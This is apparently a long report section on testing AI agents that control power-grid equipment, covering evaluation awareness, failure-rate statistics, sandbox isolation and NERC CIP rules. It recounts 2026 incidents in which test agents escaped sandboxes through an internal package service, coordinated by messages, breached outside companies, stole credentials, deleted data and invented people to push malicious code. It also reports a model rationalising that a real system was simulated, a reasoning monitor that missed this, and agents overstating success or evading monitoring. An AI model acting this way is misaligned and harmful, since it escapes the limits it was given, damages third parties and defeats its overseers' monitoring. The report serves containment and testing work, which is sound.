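An agent can also mistake a live system for a test. According to The Decoder's article on a 2025 study by Apollo Research and the MATS research programme, models tend to overestimate the likelihood that they are being tested. On a live power line, an agent that makes this mistake could take risks it would avoid if it believed the equipment was real.

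In 2026, Anthropic investigated incidents outside critical infrastructure in which Claude models reached real systems during security exercises that they had been told were offline. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it mostly acted as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

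Anthropic also showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time and without the earlier steps. These copies were much more likely to judge that the system was real. Anthropic concludes that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing. Stating "this is a live system" in the instructions would help an agent that was honestly mistaken, but might help less if the agent was reasoning like this.

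When Anthropic later tried out a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A runtime check on a power line should therefore judge the proposed command and the state of the line, and ignore the agent's conclusion about whether the line is real.

A utility could accidentally lead an agent to mistake live work for a test. If an engineer copies the agent's instructions from the sandbox and leaves in a line about simulated plants, the agent starts live work with a false description of its surroundings. An agent with a memory might also keep notes from months of testing in which none of its commands took effect. In its published principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, Anthropic asks the model to "behave as if the consequences may be real" even when it suspects a test. An agent that did so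 reliably would avoid the mistake in both cases.

### Ordinary reasons for a difference

An agent can behave differently in testing and in use even if it never considers whether it is being tested. Some of the best measurements come from a joint exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI safety institutes and similar offices. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants from eight countries and the European Commission tested agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The participants' main aim was to learn how to test agents, and they did not name the models.

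Chance alone made a large difference to the results. Two openly available models tried each of 79 security puzzles ten times with the same settings. One model solved 45 of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other did so on 39. A single attempt at each puzzle would have been misleading about roughly half the set. Raising the setting that controls randomness lowered one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's.

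When testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the models often ran Python through the command line instead. Their success rates fell only slightly, but they generated many times more text. If a utility removes one of an agent's tools after testing, the agent may reach the same equipment by a route that nobody tested.

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. If an agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error at each step, and the steps were independent, it would make at least one in 2 per cent of 20-step tasks but in 63 per cent of 1,000-step tasks. The runs that Anthropic investigated took 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a ten-minute sandbox trial cannot show what an agent does after ten hours.

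Live networks may also contain other companies' agents. Unlike a fixed list of test cases, an aggregator's agent might learn which requests the utility's agent approves and change its own requests accordingly.

Finally, the supplier may change the model or its hidden instructions without telling the utility. Williams and colleagues tracked how often ChatGPT models misbehaved in real use. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although the largest changes came between models. Changes to the instructions while a model was in service may explain part of the variation. Either kind of change leaves the utility using a somewhat different agent from the one it tested.

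### What the joint exercise taught testers

The exercise also exposed faults in the tests. One puzzle gave the agent the wrong name for a file it had to open, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A simulated search tool rejected commands that the real tool accepts, so agents failed even when they used it correctly. Seah and colleagues recommend making tools realistic, partly to avoid such errors and partly to give agents fewer signs that they are in a simulation. They noticed a few agents that seemed aware they were in a simulation, including one that carried out a harmful request and added a warning about using "such simulations" responsibly.

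Testers should read the agent's steps as well as the outcome, because an agent can fail to do harm through incompetence. In Farsi, agents often began a harmful task but could not use the translated tools well enough to finish it. The Canadian team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. Similarly, a solar agent that chooses an unsafe export limit but sends it in the wrong format looks harmless until an update fixes the format.

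The results also support Trashchenkov's decision to keep language models out of the scoring. The two judge models disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient.

### Remedies and what they leave open

The obvious remedy is to make test scenarios more realistic, but realism is hard to maintain as newer models get better at spotting tests. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a recognition score beside every safety result. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models behaved harmfully much less often, and whenever they did, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this shows about how the models would behave on real systems.

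Replaying real data removes many of the signs of a test. Williams and colleagues took the openings of past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. The model classified 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. The method also predicted the direction of large changes in misbehaviour better than OpenAI's usual tests did, but it underestimated one fault by a factor of 21. It can also miss rare failures, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million.

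A utility could replay last year's export requests in the same way but, as in shadow mode, it would need a simulator whenever the agent's decision differed from the operator's. OpenAI had a similar problem with coding agents, whose commands change files and call other services. It used a second language model to simulate the replies, giving it access to past replies and a copy of the code. In the best version, another model asked to pick the real record chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, so it did barely better than guessing. Nobody knows whether a simulated control room would be as convincing.

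Shadow mode gives the agent real requests and live readings, but the software still has to reply to each command. It can reply that the command was only recorded, which reveals to the agent that nothing happened, or that the export limit has changed, which later readings may contradict.

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it produces text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signals of test awareness in all six open models it examined. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal state so that it acted in a test as it did with real users. This adjustment could make test results more accurate, but it may not work on models that were not trained for the experiment. It also requires access to the model's internal state, which suppliers of closed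 models rarely give customers. Even with that access, Anthropic says its evidence from inside Mythos 5 only weakly suggests that the model's statements did not match its internal state.

Measuring agents during real work almost entirely avoids the problem of agents recognising that they are being tested. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstated success in about 2 per cent and severe cases of evading monitoring in about another 2 per cent. A utility could collect similar figures while operators still approve each action, but by then the agent is already influencing the live network.

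### Measurements in infrastructure

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of evaluation awareness in an agent that operates infrastructure. The existing evidence comes from chats, coding, fraud and security exercises. The percentages may not apply to a solar agent, because its real requests could look almost as uniform as test cases.

A utility could make a first measurement during shadow mode by removing the labels from a mixture of sandbox and live records and asking the model which are which. It could also run matching requests in both settings and compare the agent's actions. If the agent read an independent meter before 95 per cent of approvals in the sandbox but only 60 per cent on the live line, the utility would know that the sandbox score was too favourable, even without knowing why.

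## How many successful trials would be enough?

Suppose the solar agent has never made an unsafe decision in the sandbox and behaves exactly the same way on the live line. Its sandbox record could still be luck, but it is stronger evidence of safety if it covers more trials.

### The basic calculation

Let p be the probability that the agent fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value that would make such a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

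(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an agent fails each trial with probability p, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 trials on average. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000.

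If one of n trials fails, testers need the chance of seeing at most one failure when each trial fails with probability p, which is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This falls to 5 per cent when n is about 4.7/p, so one failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Time for the clean trials at 50 decisions a day |
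|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 60 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 600 days |

Even at the last of these rates, 1 in 10,000, an agent that makes 50 decisions a day would fail once every 200 days on average.

Testers have to decide in advance whether to allow a failure. If they plan 3,000 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 4,700, an agent that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent. They also have to leave the agent unchanged after a failure, because a corrected agent is a new agent with no test record.

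A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 trials meets the 1-in-1,000 target, but has a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, an agent would need a failure rate about 30 times lower than the target. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, therefore limits the chances of both accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one. A longer test that allows a few failures can meet both limits.

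Ordinary tests of agents are much smaller. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 10 to 50 runs of a task as typical, and says an agent should succeed every time on safety-critical tasks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, calculates that even if every trial succeeds, the upper limit on the failure rate is 13.9 per cent after 20 trials and 5.8 per cent after 50. The ten public benchmarks in *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) have between 45 and 607 tasks, so even a perfect score on the largest would leave a limit of 0.5 per cent.

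### Comparison with safety integrity levels

Engineers use the standard IEC 61508 to specify how reliable a protection system must be. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL is assigned to a single safety function, such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2022).

The standard uses failures per demand (each occasion when the function must act) for functions that have to act no more than about once a year, and dangerous failures per hour for those that act more often or continuously. An annex lists how much failure-free experience existing software would need to support each level. The table uses the annex's figures for 95 per cent confidence, as reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022).

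| SIL | Failures per demand | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

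These numbers follow the 3/n rule, applied to the stricter end of each band. A supplier could therefore present 30,000 clean trials as evidence for SIL 3. But the solar agent acts 50 times a day, so the hourly figures apply. One failure in 10,000 decisions is one every 4,800 hours, which would be about 20 times too often even for SIL 1 if every failure were dangerous. Showing that the agent met the looser end of SIL 1 would take about 625,000 clean decisions, or 34 years on the live line. Even then the agent would not have a SIL, because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers specify, design and maintain the system.

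### Why running time cannot show one failure in a billion hours

In civil aviation, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this is less extreme than it sounds, because it still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

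By the 3/n rule, showing that a system fails no more than once per billion hours on average takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) works out a similar case, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

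Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar answer by asking what an observer should believe. An observer who knows nothing about a program beforehand, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Other evidence, such as a supplier's record, provides limited help. If a supplier's last eight products all met their targets, the same reasoning gives the ninth a 90 per cent chance of meeting its own, which is far too weak to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

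Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the common faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini give the test record of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Having several programs vote doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the majority is wrong in about three runs in a trillion. But when other researchers gave 27 separately written versions of a program the same million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. The same doubt applies to the panel of different language models that Lee and colleagues suggested for the nuclear control room. Testers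 would have to measure how often the models fail together, which takes as many trials as testing one very reliable system.

### What the count assumes

Testers should not count repeats of the same request as independent trials. Suppose they submit 200 different requests ten times each, and the agent always mishandles one particular kind of request, which makes up 1 per cent of all requests. There is a 13 per cent chance that none of the 200 is of that kind, and repeating them doesn't change this. With 2,000 different requests, the chance of missing that kind would be negligible.

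Independence is harder to judge when a task has several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. Testers start the agent at each step in turn and see whether it can complete that step. Suppose it fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results are enough to conclude that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1 per cent. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same evidence supports that conclusion for only 10 attempts. An agent that remembers a password from an earlier attempt is closer to the second case.

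The method also assumes that nothing in live use makes a step easier than it was in the test. For example, a misleading note might get the agent through every step in 1 per cent of sessions, with the agent failing every step in the others. Multiplying the pass rates from separate tests of two steps would give a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must occur in the same proportions as in actual use, because a program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. Similarly, a solar agent tested only from October to December has no record of how it performs during the rest of the year.

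The count of successful trials applies only to an unchanged agent, so a new model version restarts it unless engineers can show that the change doesn't matter. If the supplier updates the model every 90 days, the utility sees only 4,500 live decisions from each version. If all of them are safe, they support an upper limit of about 1 in 1,500 on the rate of unsafe decisions.

If the evaluator misses half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean trials show only that the agent fails less than once in 500 trials. Butler and Finelli note that judging an answer can take longer than producing it. An engineer who spent three minutes on each of 30,000 decisions would need 1,500 hours. The requirement the engineer checks against might also be wrong. In a British study of 34 control-system incidents, cited by IEC, the specification was the primary cause in 44 per cent.

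Daniels and Tudor think these assumptions hold so rarely that engineers should not calculate failure rates for software at all. The main aviation software standard also rejects such figures, while IEC 61508 accepts them. Part of the objection is weaker for language-model agents, because their answers vary by chance even when the input stays the same. But the calculation assumes a constant probability of failure, and an agent's may change as its memory grows. The 3/n rule is more useful for rejecting a claimed failure rate than for proving one. For example, fifty trials without a failure cannot support a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000, even if every assumption holds.

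### What simulation adds

Simulation makes the larger numbers of trials practical. Runs in Xia's main experiment cost an average of about 4 cents each, so 30,000 runs at that rate would cost about $1,200 in model fees. If each run took a minute and 100 copies ran in parallel, they would finish in five hours. The same number of ten-minute runs on one set of real hardware would take nearly seven months of continuous testing.

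Slow systems gain the most from accelerated testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing instead of a million if each input took a tenth of a second to test. They call such figures optimistic because slow systems usually do more computing for each input. Language-model agents do too. Still, the solar agent could complete its 625,000 decisions in simulation in four or five days, though the result would count only if the simulator matched the real line.

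Testers can also choose rare cases deliberately. Suppose one request in 1,000 arrives while a voltage sensor is faulty. A random sample of 3,000 requests would contain about three of these, too few to learn much. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes how testers can instead divide operating conditions into classes, test each class, and weight each result by how often they expect that class to occur. They might create 1,000 faulty-sensor cases and find that the agent fails in ten, a failure rate of 1 per cent. Since this class makes up a thousandth of all requests, it adds 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate.

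The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the weight given to each condition. If sensors are actually faulty during one request in 50, the same ten failures add 1 in 5,000 to the estimate, twenty times as much as before. Conditions that nobody thought of get a weight of zero, so the estimate leaves out any failures they would cause.

This method doesn't remove the need to test ordinary requests either. If 2,000 of them all succeed, the limit for that class is still about 1 in 670, which is far larger than the contribution from the faulty sensors. Testers can run fewer ordinary requests only if they add an argument from physics, such as that when the voltage is at 1.00, no request these plants could make would push it past 1.05. They can then focus on the requests that could cause harm.

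### Giving the safety claim to a separate system

Engineers have long avoided needing billions of test hours by not relying on complex software for safety. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting critical functions into separate, simple subsystems. As an example of modest claims, they cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

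For the solar line, that means first limiting the agent's authority. In the earlier example, a request for 600 kilowatts raised the voltage from 1.035 to 1.051. If the inverters could export at most an extra 400 kilowatts, whatever the agent approved, the voltage would rise only to about 1.046.

The second part is a relay that disconnects the plants when the voltage is too high. Suppose the agent makes one unsafe decision in 20,000, or one every 400 days, and the relay fails on one demand in 500, which is within the band for SIL 2. If the two fail independently, they will fail together about once in 550 years. Supporting these two rates by trials alone would take 60,000 decisions by the agent and 1,500 operations of the relay, all without a failure. If the agent had to meet the combined rate of one failure in 10 million decisions by itself, it would need 30 million trials without a failure.

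The relay is also easier to check by other means. It compares one measurement with one limit, so engineers can inspect the logic and test it at every relevant voltage. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that, in general, engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if few of its parts interact, and in simple ways.

The calculation fails if the agent and the relay share a weakness, such as a common voltage sensor. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, wants protection to be independent of the control system and prefers simple technology. For an ordinary control system, it accepts a claimed failure rate no lower than one in 100,000 hours. A designer who relies on a lower rate has to treat the controller as safety-related.

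An operator is a weaker safeguard than a relay. HSE typically assumes that operators fail to take the correct action one in every ten times it is needed, and at best one in every hundred.

The agent still needs testing, because the relay has to block each of its unsafe decisions. If the agent made one every day instead of every 400 days, the same relay would let one through about every 17 months. Testers can realistically measure whether an agent fails daily or yearly, but they could never show that it fails only once in a billion hours.

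Separate protection is not always possible. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains that in many machines and railway signalling systems, safety depends on the control functions working continuously, so those functions must meet the safety standard themselves. On a power grid, disconnecting equipment can also make a problem worse, as it did in the Iberian blackout. A relay also responds only to what it measures. If an agent kept postponing a transformer's maintenance, the voltage would stay normal and the relay would not act.

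## Can the test environment contain the agent?

Each sandbox trial gives an agent another chance to reach something outside the sandbox, and an agent may go through thousands of trials. The sandbox may hold a powerful model that nobody has fully assessed, sometimes with its usual safeguards switched off so that testers can measure everything it can do. The sandbox may also share a network, a password or a supplier with live systems. In 2026 four AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests.

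### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

All the incidents described here happened during tests of hacking ability, which developers use to decide what safeguards a model needs. In a common format called capture the flag, the agent must break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers usually turn off the filters that block hacking, because the filters would hide the ability the tests are meant to measure.

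The largest case began inside OpenAI, where, as *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes, agents were tested in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. The agents could install software through an internal package service, which had internet access to download the packages. They exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to get online and also used it to leave messages for one another. They then looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data and credentials. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

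Staff had missed several warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw disallowed internet access and messages between agents, but the people who led the response to a security incident in July did not know how significant this was. A letter to OpenAI from Casar, a US congressman, points out that the company's security systems also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that testing continued. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the package service. Staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents were online again. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It later found that the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

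A simpler mistake caused incidents at all four developers. Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests, gave models capture-the-flag exercises that should have had no internet connection, but its test machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic later added a fourth incident:

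- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. It used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
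- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

An OpenAI model also mistook a real website for a fictional target with the same name. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model found and used credentials for operating the site, and that Irregular has found no effect beyond the site's own data. In a statement quoted by Shepparton News, Meta said its model had exploited a flaw in a third-party service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model changed the company's internal systems.

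Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model took no information. Irregular told Sabin that it had fixed all the faults it knew of.

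The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download the tools a human attacker would use. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human reviewer refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

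| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When the developer or tester learned of it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September |
| Anthropic: the other three models | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19 July | 21 July |
| AISI's test of several developers' models | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
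| OpenAI: Irregular's test | Not stated | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August |

AISI was the quickest to respond. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour, though by then the agents had been active for up to three days. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed the January incident, so it later searched 481 million. Operators who have heard of no sandbox escapes therefore have little reason to assume that none happened.

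### The Australian guidance of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published *Securing AI testing environments*, which gives advice on containment to organisations that test an agent's hacking ability or prepare it for work in cyber defence. It concentrates on agents that can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and on tests with reduced safeguards. It excludes live systems and does not cover tests of an agent's control of a power line or a water plant. Much of it still applies to those tests, because an agent on an infrastructure test rig also has tools, credentials and a network.

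The first recommended action is threat modelling, in which staff work out before a test how the agent could misuse what it has been given. Someone tracing every route out of OpenAI's sandbox would have found that the package service, which looked like a harmless way to install software, was the only machine with internet access that agents could use.

ASD also recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. A password that expires after an hour is of little use to an agent that finds it the next day. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that another developer's agent had left in public view.

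The advice also covers monitoring, human oversight and incident response plans. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), a voluntary American document, adds that organisations should check that their monitors work. It also recommends verifying containment before restarting agents after an incident. OpenAI's July restart shows why, since rebuilding the package service had closed one route but left others open.

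Finally, organisations should rehearse an emergency shutdown and make sure operators can stop a test or isolate its systems. Since its incident, OpenAI has expected staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That may be fast enough to limit a theft of data, but it would be far too slow if an agent had a route to a live substation, where it could open a breaker in a second. A utility needs a shutdown procedure too, but it has to rely mainly on the agent having no such route.

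ASD also warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. In Irregular's tests, telling the models that they had no internet access did not stop them from using it.

### Isolating an OT test rig

None of the developers' accounts mentions industrial control equipment. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned in a letter about Meta's incident that similar gaps could let a future model compromise critical infrastructure. A utility's own tests should be less dangerous in one respect, because the utility can leave the safeguards on and has no reason to tell the agent to break into anything. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses.

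However, good infrastructure tests include a task that the agent cannot complete, which was one of the conditions behind the incidents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible to complete by legitimate means. Testers of the solar agent deliberately withhold meter readings and make commands fail. They should give the agent an acceptable way to stop, such as calling an operator, and count the trial as failed if the agent looks for another route.

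**Physical separation** means that the rig has its own cables and network switches. A utility can instead configure one switch to keep the plant and the rig apart, but then a single wrong setting can connect them. Less obvious links between the two include a supplier's remote support connection, an engineer's laptop, and a server that sends software updates to both networks. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to be ready to isolate systems for three months, which gives Australian operators another reason to map these links.

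Engineers then have to check the separation. Anthropic says testing every internet path before the exercises could have helped prevent its incidents. On a rig, engineers would try to reach the internet and the plant from every machine, including the controllers, and repeat this after any change. If an outside company runs the rig, the contract should specify who does these checks. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

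**One-way data transfer** from the plant to the rig is most reliable with a data diode. This device has a light source on the plant's side and only a light sensor on the rig's side, so no software error can make the sensor transmit. But many programs require a reply to each message, so engineers need extra software on both sides. The rig also cannot request a lost reading again.

A diode also can't stop people from carrying files back. If the agent writes new relay settings on the rig and an engineer loads them at the substation, the agent has changed the live system without any network connection. Engineers should review such a file as they would one from an unknown supplier.

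**No production credentials** should be on the rig. They can easily end up there because engineers often build a virtual controller by copying a real one, including its stored passwords and certificates. If all 26 solar plants use the same maintenance password, one copy gives the agent access to every plant it can reach. Engineers can replace the passwords with new ones that work only on the rig, then search the copied files for the old ones.

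The engineering data in a test environment needs protection even if the agent never escapes. A good digital twin contains the network diagram, the relay settings and the controllers' programs, and it can calculate which outages would do the most damage. An attacker who stole it could plan and rehearse an attack on the real network. If several utilities share a testbed, one leak could expose all of them. A utility can encrypt the data, limit each trial to the part of the network it needs, and delete the copies afterwards.

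### Realism against isolation

Making a test environment more realistic tends to add connections or sensitive data. A faithful copy of the solar line gives its virtual controllers the same names and network addresses as the real ones. If someone then connects the rig to the live network by mistake, a command meant for a copy will also work on the original. The real companies that shared a name with a fictional target suffered from the same kind of coincidence. Engineers can avoid this by changing the addresses on the rig, but then the trials will not show whether the agent's list of real addresses is correct. They can check that list against the utility's records without running the agent.

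The language model is often the hardest part to isolate. Most commercial models run on the supplier's servers, so the agent needs a connection out of the rig. Engineers can put the program that connects to the model on a separate machine and allow only approved kinds of command from it into the rig. The machines inside then have no route to the internet. But the separate machine has access to both sides, as OpenAI's package service did, so it needs the closest monitoring. The supplier also receives any engineering data in the agent's messages. A model with downloadable weights could run entirely inside the rig, but its test results would be weak evidence about a different model the utility planned to use.

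AISI's experience suggests that testers should reconsider this balance whenever they test a more capable model. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing the design of its tests. It now requires a specific justification for giving agents internet access.

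The solar agent probably does not need the open internet. It might use weather forecasts and messages from aggregators, but engineers can supply recorded forecasts and simulated messages from a machine on the rig. This loses some realism, because a real service can change its format without notice or go offline at a bad moment. Testers can imitate the failures they think of and look for others in shadow mode.

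Before shadow mode begins, engineers should test whether the data link is one-way. They can send a harmless request from the agent's side, such as asking a controller for the time, and check the controller's log to confirm that the request never arrived.

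## How do existing sector rules limit what an agent may do?

An agent that passes every test must still comply with the rules that regulators and standards bodies set for its industry. Most of these rules predate language-model agents, and few mention AI. They limit agents indirectly by specifying which equipment software may access, who must stay in charge and what checks must come before a change.

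The table shows roughly how far an agent may go under rules in three sectors. "Approval" means that a qualified person confirms each action.

| | Read data | Advise | Act with approval | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large grid control centres, North America | Yes, with protection for sensitive data | Yes | Possible, but the agent then comes under strict cyber rules | No explicit ban, but hard to reconcile with the rules on access and cloud services |
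| Local distribution lines, North America | Yes | Yes | NERC's cyber standards mostly do not apply | NERC's cyber standards mostly do not apply |
| Nuclear plants, US and Britain | Yes | Yes | Minor equipment, after a safety review; unsettled for reactor controls | Not reactor controls or protection, unless the regulator accepts the design |
| Process plants, such as refineries | Yes | Yes | Yes, in ordinary control | Yes, in ordinary control; in practice not in safety functions |

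### The testing rule for grid control centres

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the cyber security of the bulk power system, meaning large power stations and high-voltage lines. They are mandatory in the United States, where violations can bring fines of more than $1 million a day. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve each standard.

CIP-010 comes closest to a legal duty to use a sandbox. Before changing certain systems, a utility must try the change in a test environment, or in production in a way that minimises adverse effects. The version in force is CIP-010-4, but in March 2026 FERC approved a successor, CIP-010-5, in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), as part of a package that makes it easier for utilities to use virtual machines. The new versions become mandatory on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's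 *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Utilities can adopt them early on one of three dates, the first of which was 26 November 2026.

The duty to test covers only systems that NERC classes as high-impact, and these exist only at large control centres, such as the California ISO's. A substation or power station, however large, is at most medium-impact. Its owner must authorise changes and check the security controls, but does not have to test the changes first. The solar line with 26 plants is part of a local distribution network, so the standard would not normally apply to it.

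Even at a large control centre, a system falls into this class only if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that can open breakers would qualify, but the California ISO's agents probably would not, because they review the next day's outage requests overnight. A utility can therefore avoid much of the burden by giving an agent advisory work that isn't urgent.

The test also has a narrow purpose. NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires the utility to check that a change has not weakened its security controls, for example by opening a network port or disabling a log, and *CIP-010-4* has the same aim. Neither version requires the utility to check whether an agent makes good decisions, so an agent that always opened the wrong breaker could pass the test.

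Some changes to an agent would not trigger the test. Under CIP-010-4, a utility keeps a baseline for each system, a list that includes its software, open ports and security patches, and tests any change that departs from it. CIP-010-5 instead applies to changes that alter the behaviour of a security control, and the utility defines which changes do so. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a supplier's model update can change the advice an operator sees without changing the baseline. New instructions for the agent could do the same.

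CIP-010-4 and CIP-010-5 both waive the test in emergencies, such as a natural disaster or an imminent equipment failure. CIP-010-4 also allows an exception where testing is technically infeasible, but CIP-010-5 drops that exception for this requirement.

The rule also requires the utility to write down how its test environment differs from the production system and how it allowed for each difference, which would suit agents well. A tester of the solar agent could record that the simulated inverters respond in one second and the real ones in eight. Such a list can't include a difference that nobody has noticed, like the wrong cable record in Xia's example.

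### Access, cloud services and certified operators

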